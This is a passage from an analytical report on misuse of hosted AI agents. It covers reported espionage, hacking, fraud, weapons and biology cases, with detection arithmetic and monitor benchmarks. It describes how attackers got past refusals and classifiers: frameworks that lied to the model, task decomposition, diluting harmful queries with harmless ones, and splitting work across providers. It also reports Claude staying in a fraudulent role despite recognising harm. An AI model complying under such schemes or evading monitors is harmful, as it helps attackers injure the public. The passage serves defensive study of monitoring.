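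Other materials may be getting easier to obtain without any AI. Anthropic says that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easy access to ordinary lab equipment have weakened a barrier that used to protect the public without anyone having to enforce it. If so, public safety depends more on suppliers' checks on the remaining sensitive items.

### Biology tools and automated laboratories

An agent's own knowledge of biology matters less if it can use specialist software. Biological design tools are AI systems built for narrow problems, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing a new protein. They can do things that a general language model can't, but they are hard to use. A reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience, writing for Transformer, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and could make little sense of the results.

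An agent could choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and explain its output. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects biologists to use agents this way within a few years. Some legitimate versions already exist. Anthropic says one of them, Biomni, uses Claude to speed up the analysis of biological data and even automate the design of experiments. Most design tools are open source and lack guardrails, so a hosted agent's safeguards may be the only ones in the process. A study by the think tank and RAND, a research organisation, found that tools with more potential for misuse were no less likely to be openly available.

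These examples show that agents can make specialist software easier to use, but not that an agent can design a working weapon with it. Experts told Transformer they doubted that even the most brilliant virologists could create a pathogen to specification with the AI of early 2026, though some were uneasy about how little anyone knows.

Cloud laboratories, which are automated and take orders over the internet, could remove more of the physical work. An agent could in principle use one to run an experiment, read the result and design the next experiment without anyone at a bench, just as a coding agent runs a program and corrects it. Transformer reports that tasks such as protein synthesis still involve too many complex steps to automate fully, but that cloud laboratories are beginning to reduce the need for hands-on skill.

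### Do physical checks survive a jailbreak?

There is a good case that checks outside the AI would still work after a jailbreak. A supplier's screening software uses different evidence from the AI company's classifiers, and different people often run it. A jailbreak also can't supply manual skill or make a failed experiment work. Manheim and Batalis both argue that the most useful protection against biological attacks lies outside AI, partly because these checks would also stop someone who used an open model or no model.

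However, the jailbroken agent that wrote the plan may also help the attacker explain an order to a supplier or redesign it after a refusal. The checks are then not fully independent, because a better agent makes each of them easier to pass. Suppliers may also judge orders one at a time and see only those placed with them. A per-query classifier has the same weakness when a harmful project consists of harmless-looking requests.

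The first argument seems stronger for novices, at least with the models tested so far. An agent can't simply invent a customer's identity and laboratory if the supplier verifies them, and the laboratory trial suggests that most novices would fail even after the materials arrived. These checks would stop fewer trained biologists, who may already have the skill, the equipment and a credible reason to order. Trained biologists can also spot and correct an agent's mistakes. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about them than about novices. But few trained biologists wish to cause harm. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

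How much an agent can carry out will depend heavily on how cloud laboratories screen customers and orders as these laboratories become more capable. A laboratory that verifies who is behind each order and reviews the whole series of experiments would add a check at the point where the agent most needs outside help. If the laboratory accepted orders from anyone with a working account, the agent could order bench work as it would use any other tool, and the 30 bench queries in the example above could become unnecessary, along with most of the other 70.

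## What do real misuse cases show?

Anthropic's threat reports of November 2025 and September 2026 contain no case in which an agent carried out an entire weapons project from one jailbroken instruction. The closest cases are in hacking, where an agent can often tell immediately whether a step worked, and a few human decisions sometimes led to hours of work by the agent. People who used Claude for weapons software or sensitive biology mostly used it repeatedly, often over many sessions.

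### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

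The group had built a program to run Claude. An operator entered a target, and the program had Claude divide the attack into small technical tasks for subagents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators lied to Claude about what the work was for. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data, stopping at set points for a person's approval. The full version of Anthropic's report gives times for two stages.

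| Stage | Claude's work | The operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In both stages, Claude worked for roughly 20 to 30 minutes for every minute the operator spent. These figures don't include the time spent building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He estimates that without Claude, the hacking would have taken a team of about ten. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

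The group seems to have solved the problem of Claude's refusals mostly once, in the framework, and then reused the solution on each target. If each human decision had carried an independent 5% chance of detection, Anthropic would have had only a 19–26% chance of noticing the attack on any one target. Over 30 targets, with at least 120 decisions, the chance would have been 99.8%. The real chance was probably lower, because the decisions all relied on one framework and so weren't independent, and many of the attacks may have ended early. But the volume of activity does seem to have exposed the group. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and at the peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second.

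A weapons project might not expose itself this way. The hackers used the labour they saved to attack more organisations, but someone who wants one weapon has less reason to run the project 30 times.

Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them, while a stage of the attack took a few hours. It also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have ended those teams' access.

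### A thousand prompts in Mexico

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government networks. Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent, but the hacker kept trying until a jailbreak worked. Claude then ran thousands of commands on the networks, though it still occasionally refused.

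Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records* reports that the hacker sent 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The jailbreak gave the hacker a fast assistant, but directing it still took many prompts rather than one instruction.

These numbers are hard to explain if each prompt was checked independently. At a 5% detection rate, there would be practically no chance of getting 1,088 prompts through. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.06%. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Claims Journal's report suggests that it acted after Gambit raised the case. Perhaps Anthropic's checks rarely recognised this kind of hacking, the jailbreak got past nearly all of them, or the company was slow to act on what they flagged.

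The hacker also turned to OpenAI's models. OpenAI says its tools refused to help, but TechRadar reports that a program the hacker used sent stolen data through OpenAI's API and produced 2,597 reports on 305 servers. The extent of the damage is disputed too. Mexico's electoral institute says it found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denies being breached.

### Hacking and fraud in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some hackers used Claude only as an engineering assistant. A Russian espionage group chose its own targets but automated much of the rest, and its operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. In the most automated cases, agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. A criminal group's agents did nearly all the work of copying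 more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Chinese-speaking hackers had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule with nobody present.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. A company that looked only for long unattended runs would have missed those breaches.

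Bans and account histories were less useful when the attacker used somebody else's account. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media outlets. This work would have appeared in Anthropic's records mixed with the rightful owners' traffic.

The clearest case of one instruction replacing many is a fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 personas, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in role in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. No single exchange revealed the scheme, so checking more of them one at a time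 would have added little. In a few samples, Claude identified harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in role anyway.

Attackers can also find a jailbreak first and then use it on a large scale. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority of these requests, but the lab used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. This is the selection problem from the Beta model, in which a jailbreak that has already passed many checks is more likely to pass the next.

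### Weapons software and procurement

Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons look less like single runs. In the most serious, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

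Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell hid its goals and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. It also had to return to Claude when something physical went wrong. It test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. No agent could have continued the work without a report of the result from the test site.

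Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the cell had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. The cell also had its own hardware and expertise, as did the people in the other weapons development cases, so these cases are weak evidence of what a novice could do.

In another case, a China-based user had Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and then criticise successive drafts as a hostile reviewer. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A defence researcher in China took a program for suppressing air defences through 12 versions and, partway through, changed its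 default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, which a check on the first request could not have detected.

The other two cases involved intelligence and purchasing. One China-based user spent dozens of sessions studying foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. The other, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, sought goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. Claude helped find suppliers and draft tender documents, and browser agents collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender. This replaced a good deal of clerical work of a kind any weapons project would need.

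Anthropic says procurement is particularly hard to detect because each price request or supplier search looks mundane. But the user who made these requests also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer would learn more from one of those briefings than from dozens of price requests, but would need to connect the briefing to the requests.

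### The biological cases

In Anthropic's descriptions of its five biological cases, no agent carried out a biology project unattended. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, though such work could also help with vaccines. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

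The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, and that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results. Claude also wrote much of the code that diverted biology requests to other models, which was closer to agent work than anything it did on the virus.

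In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The research group probably had physical samples of the virus. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic judges that they gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and some ideas for studies. The case fits the original argument's assumption that a weapons project needs many queries, but Anthropic found the activity only after the researcher had received a great many answers.

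The third case comes closest to compression. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The classifiers did not block it, because the project was dual-use and explicitly about weakening a virus. A company has much less time to act when the work takes an hour instead of several weeks, although an application is still a long way from an experiment.

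The reseller's account also served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that tracked the account's history would have treated all their projects as one person's work.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. The catalogue also covered substances that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

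Nobody seems to have needed a jailbreak in the last three cases. If a request passes as legitimate research, it matters little how many times a jailbreak would have had to work. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not take any of this as evidence that Claude has made a biological attack imminent.

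### Decomposition and compression

The form of a request can strongly affect whether Claude refuses it. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Claude also refused explicit requests from two Iranian surveillance units to profile people, but it helped them build much of the software for doing so.

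This is decomposition, which spreads a task over many requests that each look harmless, whereas compression puts the task into one run. In the formula 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, decomposition lowers d, the chance of detecting each request, because each request contains less evidence of the purpose. Compression lowers n, the number of requests checked, if the company checks only what people type. Suppose d is 5%. The chance of catching someone over 100 independent requests is then 99.4%. It falls to 39% if decomposition cuts d to 0.5%. If d stays at 5% and compression reduces the 100 requests to five instructions, as in the earlier examples, it falls to 23%.

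A company facing decomposition often has days or weeks to act, but it has to connect requests that may be spread across sessions or accounts. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. With compression, the instruction and the steps that follow from it may all be in one trajectory, so the company has less to connect. But it may also have less time to act, since some of the 2026 hackers went from first access to stolen data within two or three hours.

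An attacker can use an agent and still split the work into harmless-looking pieces. The espionage group made only a few human decisions per target, and each subagent received a piece that looked harmless. This left Anthropic with neither a slow series of human queries nor a single trajectory that showed the whole attack. However, Claude divided up the attack, so at least part of the plan presumably passed through Anthropic's systems. When a person divides the work, as the Iranian developer did, the company may never see the plan. Having an agent do it saves the attacker effort but may leave the company a record of how the pieces fit together.

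### What the published cases leave out

All of these cases except the Mexican one are Anthropic's own accounts of misuse on its service. Anthropic says the 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Only one of them, a case of copying, involved its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, so a jailbroken agent may now be able to do more than these cases show.

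Outsiders can check little of this. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that the 2025 report gave no technical evidence that other organisations could use to tell whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but noted that readers still did not know how often people had to intervene. The figure of four to six decisions is best treated as Anthropic's estimate. The 2026 report gives more technical evidence for its hacking cases, but it withholds so much about the biological cases that they are harder to check. Gambit's account of the Mexican case is independent of Anthropic, though Gambit published it while announcing $61 million in funding.

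Anthropic also sees only the part of an operation that passes through Claude. The Mexican hacker used OpenAI's models as well, the chikungunya platform sent requests to a competitor, and the air-defence researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. Each company might see only a small part of such a project, one that looks fairly innocent.

Long projects are also more likely than short ones to appear in these reports. At the rate used earlier, a company has a 5% chance of catching each instruction, independently of the others. If equal numbers of people tried projects of 100 instructions and of one, the company would catch about 20 long projects for every short one. So the lack of a published case in which one instruction was enough is only weak evidence that nobody has managed it.

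## What can a defender see and stop while an agent is working?

A company that hosts an agent sees at least as much of an attacker's activity as it would through a chatbot, even if the attacker types only one instruction. The model runs on the company's computers at every step, and each call normally includes the instruction, the earlier steps and the results the tools returned. By the hundredth call, the company has a nearly full record of the task. That record may reveal a purpose that single queries would hide, which is the best reason to doubt that replacing many queries with one instruction ends the defender's advantage.

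However, the company can't stop everything it sees. With a program like Codex, many tools run on the user's own computer. The company can keep a tool from running by withholding the reply that contains the request for it. Once the reply is sent, the company can't take it back, and it learns what happened only from the next call to the model. To prevent a harmful step, a monitor has to check the tool request before the company sends it.

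The company also has to work out which calls belong together. Anthropic cannot do this reliably for separate API requests. Successive calls in one loop share most of their text, so a company could in principle match them by the shared text. Subagents make this harder because each may start from a new prompt.

### Adding up weak evidence

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to reach a decision from evidence that arrives one piece at a time. His sequential probability ratio test has three possible outcomes after each piece. A monitor using it would flag the task, clear it or keep watching.

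Suppose a crude monitor marks 40% of the steps in misuse tasks as suspicious, but also 20% of the steps in honest ones. A single mark is nearly useless, because stopping every marked step would stop a fifth of all honest steps. But a marked step is twice as likely in a misuse task as in an honest one, and an unmarked step is three-quarters as likely (60% against 80%). Wald's test adds the natural logarithm of each ratio to a running total, measured in units called nats. A marked step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and an unmarked step adds ln 0.75, or −0.29. On average, the total rises by about 0.1 nats per step in a misuse task and falls by about 0.09 in an honest one.

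The company then chooses two error rates. Let α be the chance of flagging an honest task and β the chance of clearing a misuse task. The monitor flags the task when the total reaches

ln((1 − β)/α)

and clears it when the total falls to

ln(β/(1 − α)).

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, these lines are at about 6.86 and −2.99. A task reaches the upper line when its steps so far are 950 times as likely under misuse as under honest work.

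Of the misuse tasks, 95% end at the upper line and 5% at the lower one, so the average final total is 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99, or about 6.36. At 0.1 nats a step, the monitor needs about 64 steps on average to reach a decision. If it marked only about 28% of misuse steps instead of 40%, each step would add about 0.02 nats, and the monitor would need about 320 steps.

In a long task, a defender can become much more certain of misuse by waiting for relatively few extra steps. Misuse is rare, and if one task in a million is misuse, a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags about a thousand legitimate tasks for each case of misuse. If each step provides 0.1 nats of evidence, cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million only doubles the average wait, from 64 steps to about 129.

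Clearing a task is risky because an agent could do harmless work until the monitor stops watching, so a cautious company would flag tasks but never clear them. The table shows how many misuse tasks such a monitor would flag by a given step if it flags a task when the evidence of misuse reaches 6.91 nats (ln 1000), which keeps false alarms at or below 0.1%. It assumes the evidence from each step is independent and follows a bell curve.

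| Average evidence per step | Flagged by step 30 | By step 100 | By step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 nats | under 1% | 36% | 96% |
| 0.02 nats | under 1% | 1% | 49% |

A hundred steps are enough to catch most attackers if a typical step provides 0.1 nats of evidence, but almost none if it provides 0.02. Monitoring an agent's steps can therefore make up for having fewer queries to monitor only if a typical step provides enough evidence, and a company can't tell whether its monitor will work without knowing how much evidence that is.

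A monitor that never clears a task can also be slow to detect harm that begins late in the task. After 100 ordinary steps that each subtract 0.1 nats, the total is −10, and later harmful steps must first make up that deficit. The company can prevent this by resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative, but then the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the task.

### When the total stays low

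If a jailbreak removes the signal from every step, the average evidence per step is zero, and a thousand steps give the defender no more evidence than one. This is another case of common-cause failure, and no choice of α and β corrects it. If the jailbreak makes harmful steps look more ordinary than honest ones, the trajectory looks more innocent the longer it gets.

A monitor can also wrongly flag an honest user by counting the same evidence repeatedly. An agent's instruction usually stays in its prompt, so a monitor that reads the whole prompt at every call rereads the same words. Suppose an honest user's project description contains one odd phrase that adds 0.1 nats of evidence. If the monitor counts that phrase at every call, the total passes the upper line after 69 or 70 calls, although nothing suspicious has happened since the first. Wald's arithmetic works only if the monitor scores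 just the new evidence from each step.

Finding a jailbreak that leaves little signal may be getting quicker. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that attacks its biological-weapons classifiers. The system was tested on eight questions against three generations of classifiers, and it matched or beat the best attack by human contestants in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the contests ran for weeks or months. The result covers one question at a time, so it doesn't show that the system found universal jailbreaks, and an outsider may know less about the classifiers than Anthropic does. But someone who plans to work on a weapon for months could easily spend two days searching for a jailbreak.

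Each failed attempt to jailbreak the hosted service is also evidence about the account that made it, and failures are easier to recognise than the jailbreak that eventually works. A company that adds up this evidence for each account, starting with the first refused request, may flag the attacker before the agent gets its instruction.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's newer classifiers combine evidence over a whole exchange. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe scores the reply at every token, and the system keeps a moving average of the scores that gives recent tokens the most weight. During training, the team averaged over 16 tokens at a time. Averaging stops one odd word from blocking a harmless answer, but old scores fade, so weak evidence scattered over thousands of tokens never builds up as it would in Wald's total.

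The probe makes up for some of this because it reads the model's internal activity, which depends on everything in the prompt. Earlier classifiers missed harmful requests that attackers had scattered in pieces through a long, harmless-looking text. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to reply, because it had to put the pieces together. An agent often does something similar when it combines its earlier results in a plan or report.

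The team tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first published version. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the final score weighted the probe at 55% and that classifier at 45%. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Lower correlation makes shared failures less likely. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

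These are good results for questions and answers. But the team cut the recorded conversations to 20,000 tokens for the tests that compared the probe with other classifiers, and an agent that reads documents for an hour can easily exceed that. Errors also accumulate over a task. If mistaken blocks were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would interrupt about 5% of legitimate tasks that take 100 queries.

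### Monitors that follow a task

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much a monitor gains by reading a trajectory instead of single messages. The benchmark has about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. Some contain decomposition attacks of three to thirteen requests, and others contain instructions that an outsider planted in material the agent reads.

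The benchmark measures both whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript and when. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would be too late. The benchmark counts a first flag as well timed if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the step that achieves the attacker's goal.

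The table shows results for decomposition attacks monitored by Gemma 4, a Google model. In each case, the monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and scores | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, for the purpose of the requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
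| Passages that a first model picks out of the history | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history reduced the share of missed attacks from about 22% to 4%, which directly supports the idea that a trajectory can reveal an attack that isn't visible in a single message. The team also tried nine prompts for lightweight sequential monitors, which Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. These monitors reread the user and tool messages as they accumulate and estimate the probability of a harmful goal. Two of them flagged 94% and 95% of the attacks, but the first flag was well timed in only 14% and 26% of cases, respectively.

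Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues treat an early flag as a failure because it interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything harmful. A company worried about weapons would much prefer an early flag to a late one, so the figures for all flags are more relevant here than the figures for timing. The practical drawback is that many early flags came at preparatory steps, when a reviewer who opens the record may see little that an honest scientist would not also do.

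The monitors also flagged many agents that refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and edited the copies so that the agent declines at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that scored actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. They count these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful followed. For a company looking for attackers, a refused request could be useful evidence, provided it led to closer monitoring rather than an immediate ban.

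The benchmark is probably easier than detecting real misuse. One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors. The team says that doing well on the benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary. A 10% false-alarm rate is also a hundred times the 0.1% of biology queries that Redwood Research thought people could read. A company would have to set its monitor to flag much less, and would then catch fewer attackers.

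Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) on an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only shown more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. That monitor is closer to Wald's test than one that rereads the record and judges it from scratch each time.

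### Following one user across sessions

If an attacker divides the work among sessions, no single trajectory contains all of it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a company could add up the evidence about one user across sessions. They wrote biology questions and kept 50 that strong models with safeguards refused and weak models without safeguards usually got wrong. The attacker in their tests used a weak model to split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent the parts to a strong model and combined the answers.

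Splitting worked best against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions correctly when the team asked directly, at most 19% under the jailbreaks they tried, and 51% under the best splitting method. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses. Even so, a company can make a model very resistant to jailbreaks and still leave it vulnerable to splitting.

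The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An ordinary safety classifier that checked one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split questions. After the team trained it on examples of the same attacks, those figures rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

Their user-level monitor keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from an account's history and gives them to a model, which judges the user from the whole set. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can displace with harmless queries. But when attackers mixed in many harmless queries, false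 alarms rose considerably for every monitor the team tried.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the evidence in each query. If a detector's scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to about 0.06 nats of evidence per query, and an AUC of 0.76 to about 0.5. At 0.5 nats, ten independent harmful queries should be enough to separate harmful users from honest ones with an AUC of about 0.99. The monitors saw between 10 and 400 queries per user and did much worse. The harmless queries explain part of this. A language model that reads 30 prompts may also be bad at adding up weak evidence, and the prompts' scores may be correlated.

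Harmless queries help hide harmful ones because, when each harmful query gives only weak evidence, the average evidence per query falls roughly with the square of the harmful share. Suppose a harmful query gives 0.1 nats of evidence, and the monitor can't tell which queries belong to the harmful project. If one query in ten is harmful, the average query gives about 0.001 nats. A hundred harmful queries would give 10 nats on their own, but mixed with 900 harmless ones, the total would be about 1 nat. An agent can produce harmless work with little effort from the attacker, so compressing many queries into one jailbreak could make hiding easier as well as faster.

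The Oxford transcripts contain agents taking harmful actions, whereas Brown and colleagues tested questions about biology. This may be why reading one message at a time worked fairly well on the Oxford benchmark and badly on Brown's. The desk work of a weapons project would be mostly reading and technical questions, so Brown's benchmark is probably the better guide to it. Orders and messages to suppliers would look more like the Oxford transcripts.

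### Time to react

If a person takes a day to review a flagged case, a chatbot user who spreads 100 queries over eight weeks can send about two more before the review ends. An agent that takes 100 steps in two hours will have finished long before then.

At 0.1 nats a step, Wald's test flags the attacker at about the 64th step on average. The chatbot user reaches that step on day 36, which leaves nearly three weeks for a person to act, while the agent reaches it after 77 minutes, which leaves 43 minutes. A review that takes a day ends about 23 hours after the agent finishes.

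The stop therefore has to be automatic, even if a person makes the final decision. If the monitor pauses the task at the 64th step, the reviewer can take a day to decide without the agent taking another step. OpenAI's monitor for Astra can pause or stop a task in this way, although the company built it mainly for a different problem. A pause is also easier to reverse than a ban, so a company can pause a task on weaker evidence.

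Stopping an agent at step 64 does not undo the first 63 steps. If the agent has already saved a useful file on the attacker's computer, the attacker keeps it and can try to continue on another account. How much harm a late stop prevents depends on when the agent produces the useful result. It might prevent nearly all the harm if the agent is about to place an order, but very little if the agent has already written the plan and is only correcting its references.

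A company can partly avoid this by making the agent wait only before important steps. The agent could read another article while a slower monitor checks the record, but have to wait before sending an order or delivering a finished document. Only a small share of the calls would then get the strongest check. This works only where the company can recognise the important steps, and a harmful answer can appear in an ordinary reply that uses no tool.

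The time between a failure and its discovery often matters more than the time to fix it. Anthropic contained the contractors' unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, after the model had been accessible for about two weeks. At the pace used in this report, an agent could have completed more than 160 tasks of 100 steps in those two weeks.

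### Reviewing the record afterwards

A review after the event is too late to stop a two-hour task, but it can find the jailbreak before anyone uses it again. In 2025 Anthropic explained that the offline monitors used for such reviews could outperform live classifiers because they don't have the same limits on time and computing. But by February 2026 it had given these reviews less priority for biological and chemical misuse.

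That decision is easier to defend for chatbots than for agents. When a live classifier blocks most queries, an attacker with a partial jailbreak makes slow progress, so a review adds little. But if an agent can finish within one session, the record it leaves may be the company's only chance to learn what happened, ban the account and warn a supplier before any physical work begins. Physical work takes much longer than two hours, so a review that takes several days would be too late to stop the plan but could still prevent an attack.

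Anthropic has expanded offline monitoring to cover most use of frontier agents inside the company, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The expansion followed incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests. The monitoring doesn't cover customers' use, so it doesn't reverse the decision in the February report, but it shows that the company considers such reviews practical for agents.

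Records help a defender only if someone reads them. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and that the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI led it to search its records. Those evaluations tested the models' behaviour, not customers' misuse, but a problem in a customer's trajectories could go unnoticed in the same way.

Reviews also depend on which records the company keeps. Anthropic could investigate the eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms only because it had kept the raw transcripts. If it had deleted them after a month, it could have checked only about a tenth of that period.

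The search would have worked less well for catching agent misuse, because it covered only the messages people had sent. Those messages usually show what the person wants in a chat, but a person using an agent might send just one vague instruction, while the harmful steps appear in the model's replies and tool calls. A search for agent misuse has to cover those too, which means reading far more text.

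### Traffic outside the monitors

Every call passes through the provider's computers, but not always through its safeguards, as the gap on the contractor platforms showed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. Getting hired would have had the same effect for that person as a universal jailbreak.

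Anthropic deliberately leaves some other traffic unchecked. In February 2026, it listed real-time biological classifiers among the protections for its stronger models but not for weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which it considered much less useful to an attacker. It also did not require them on a version of Claude for classified US government networks, where every user has a security clearance. Both decisions are reasonable for the models and users involved, but they rely on judgements about capability and trust that monitoring would otherwise test. Anthropic would need to reassess the judgement about capability if a weaker model becomes more useful when an agent program lets it retry and use tools.

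### Work divided among companies

Each company can add up only the evidence it sees. In a 100-step task where each step gives 0.1 nats of evidence, a company that sees every step flags about 83% of attackers, according to the earlier table. If the attacker divides the steps equally among five companies, each company sees 20 steps, or 2 nats, and flags only about 1% of attackers. The chance that at least one of the five flags the attacker is between 5% and 6%.

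The companies could recover most of the loss if they shared running totals, since Wald's test only requires adding them. But they would need to know that five accounts belong to one person, and they would have to share information about users who are almost all innocent. A single company also has to link accounts when an attacker uses several of them. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested depends on the company being able to trace all of a user's queries to one identity.

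Dividing the work also adds coordination work, because a person or an agent has to plan the division, carry results from one service to another and combine them. If a person does this, they end up doing many of the steps that an agent was supposed to take over. If a hosted agent does it, that agent's provider sees the whole plan. An attacker avoids both problems by running the coordinating agent on their own computer.

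### Open-weight models

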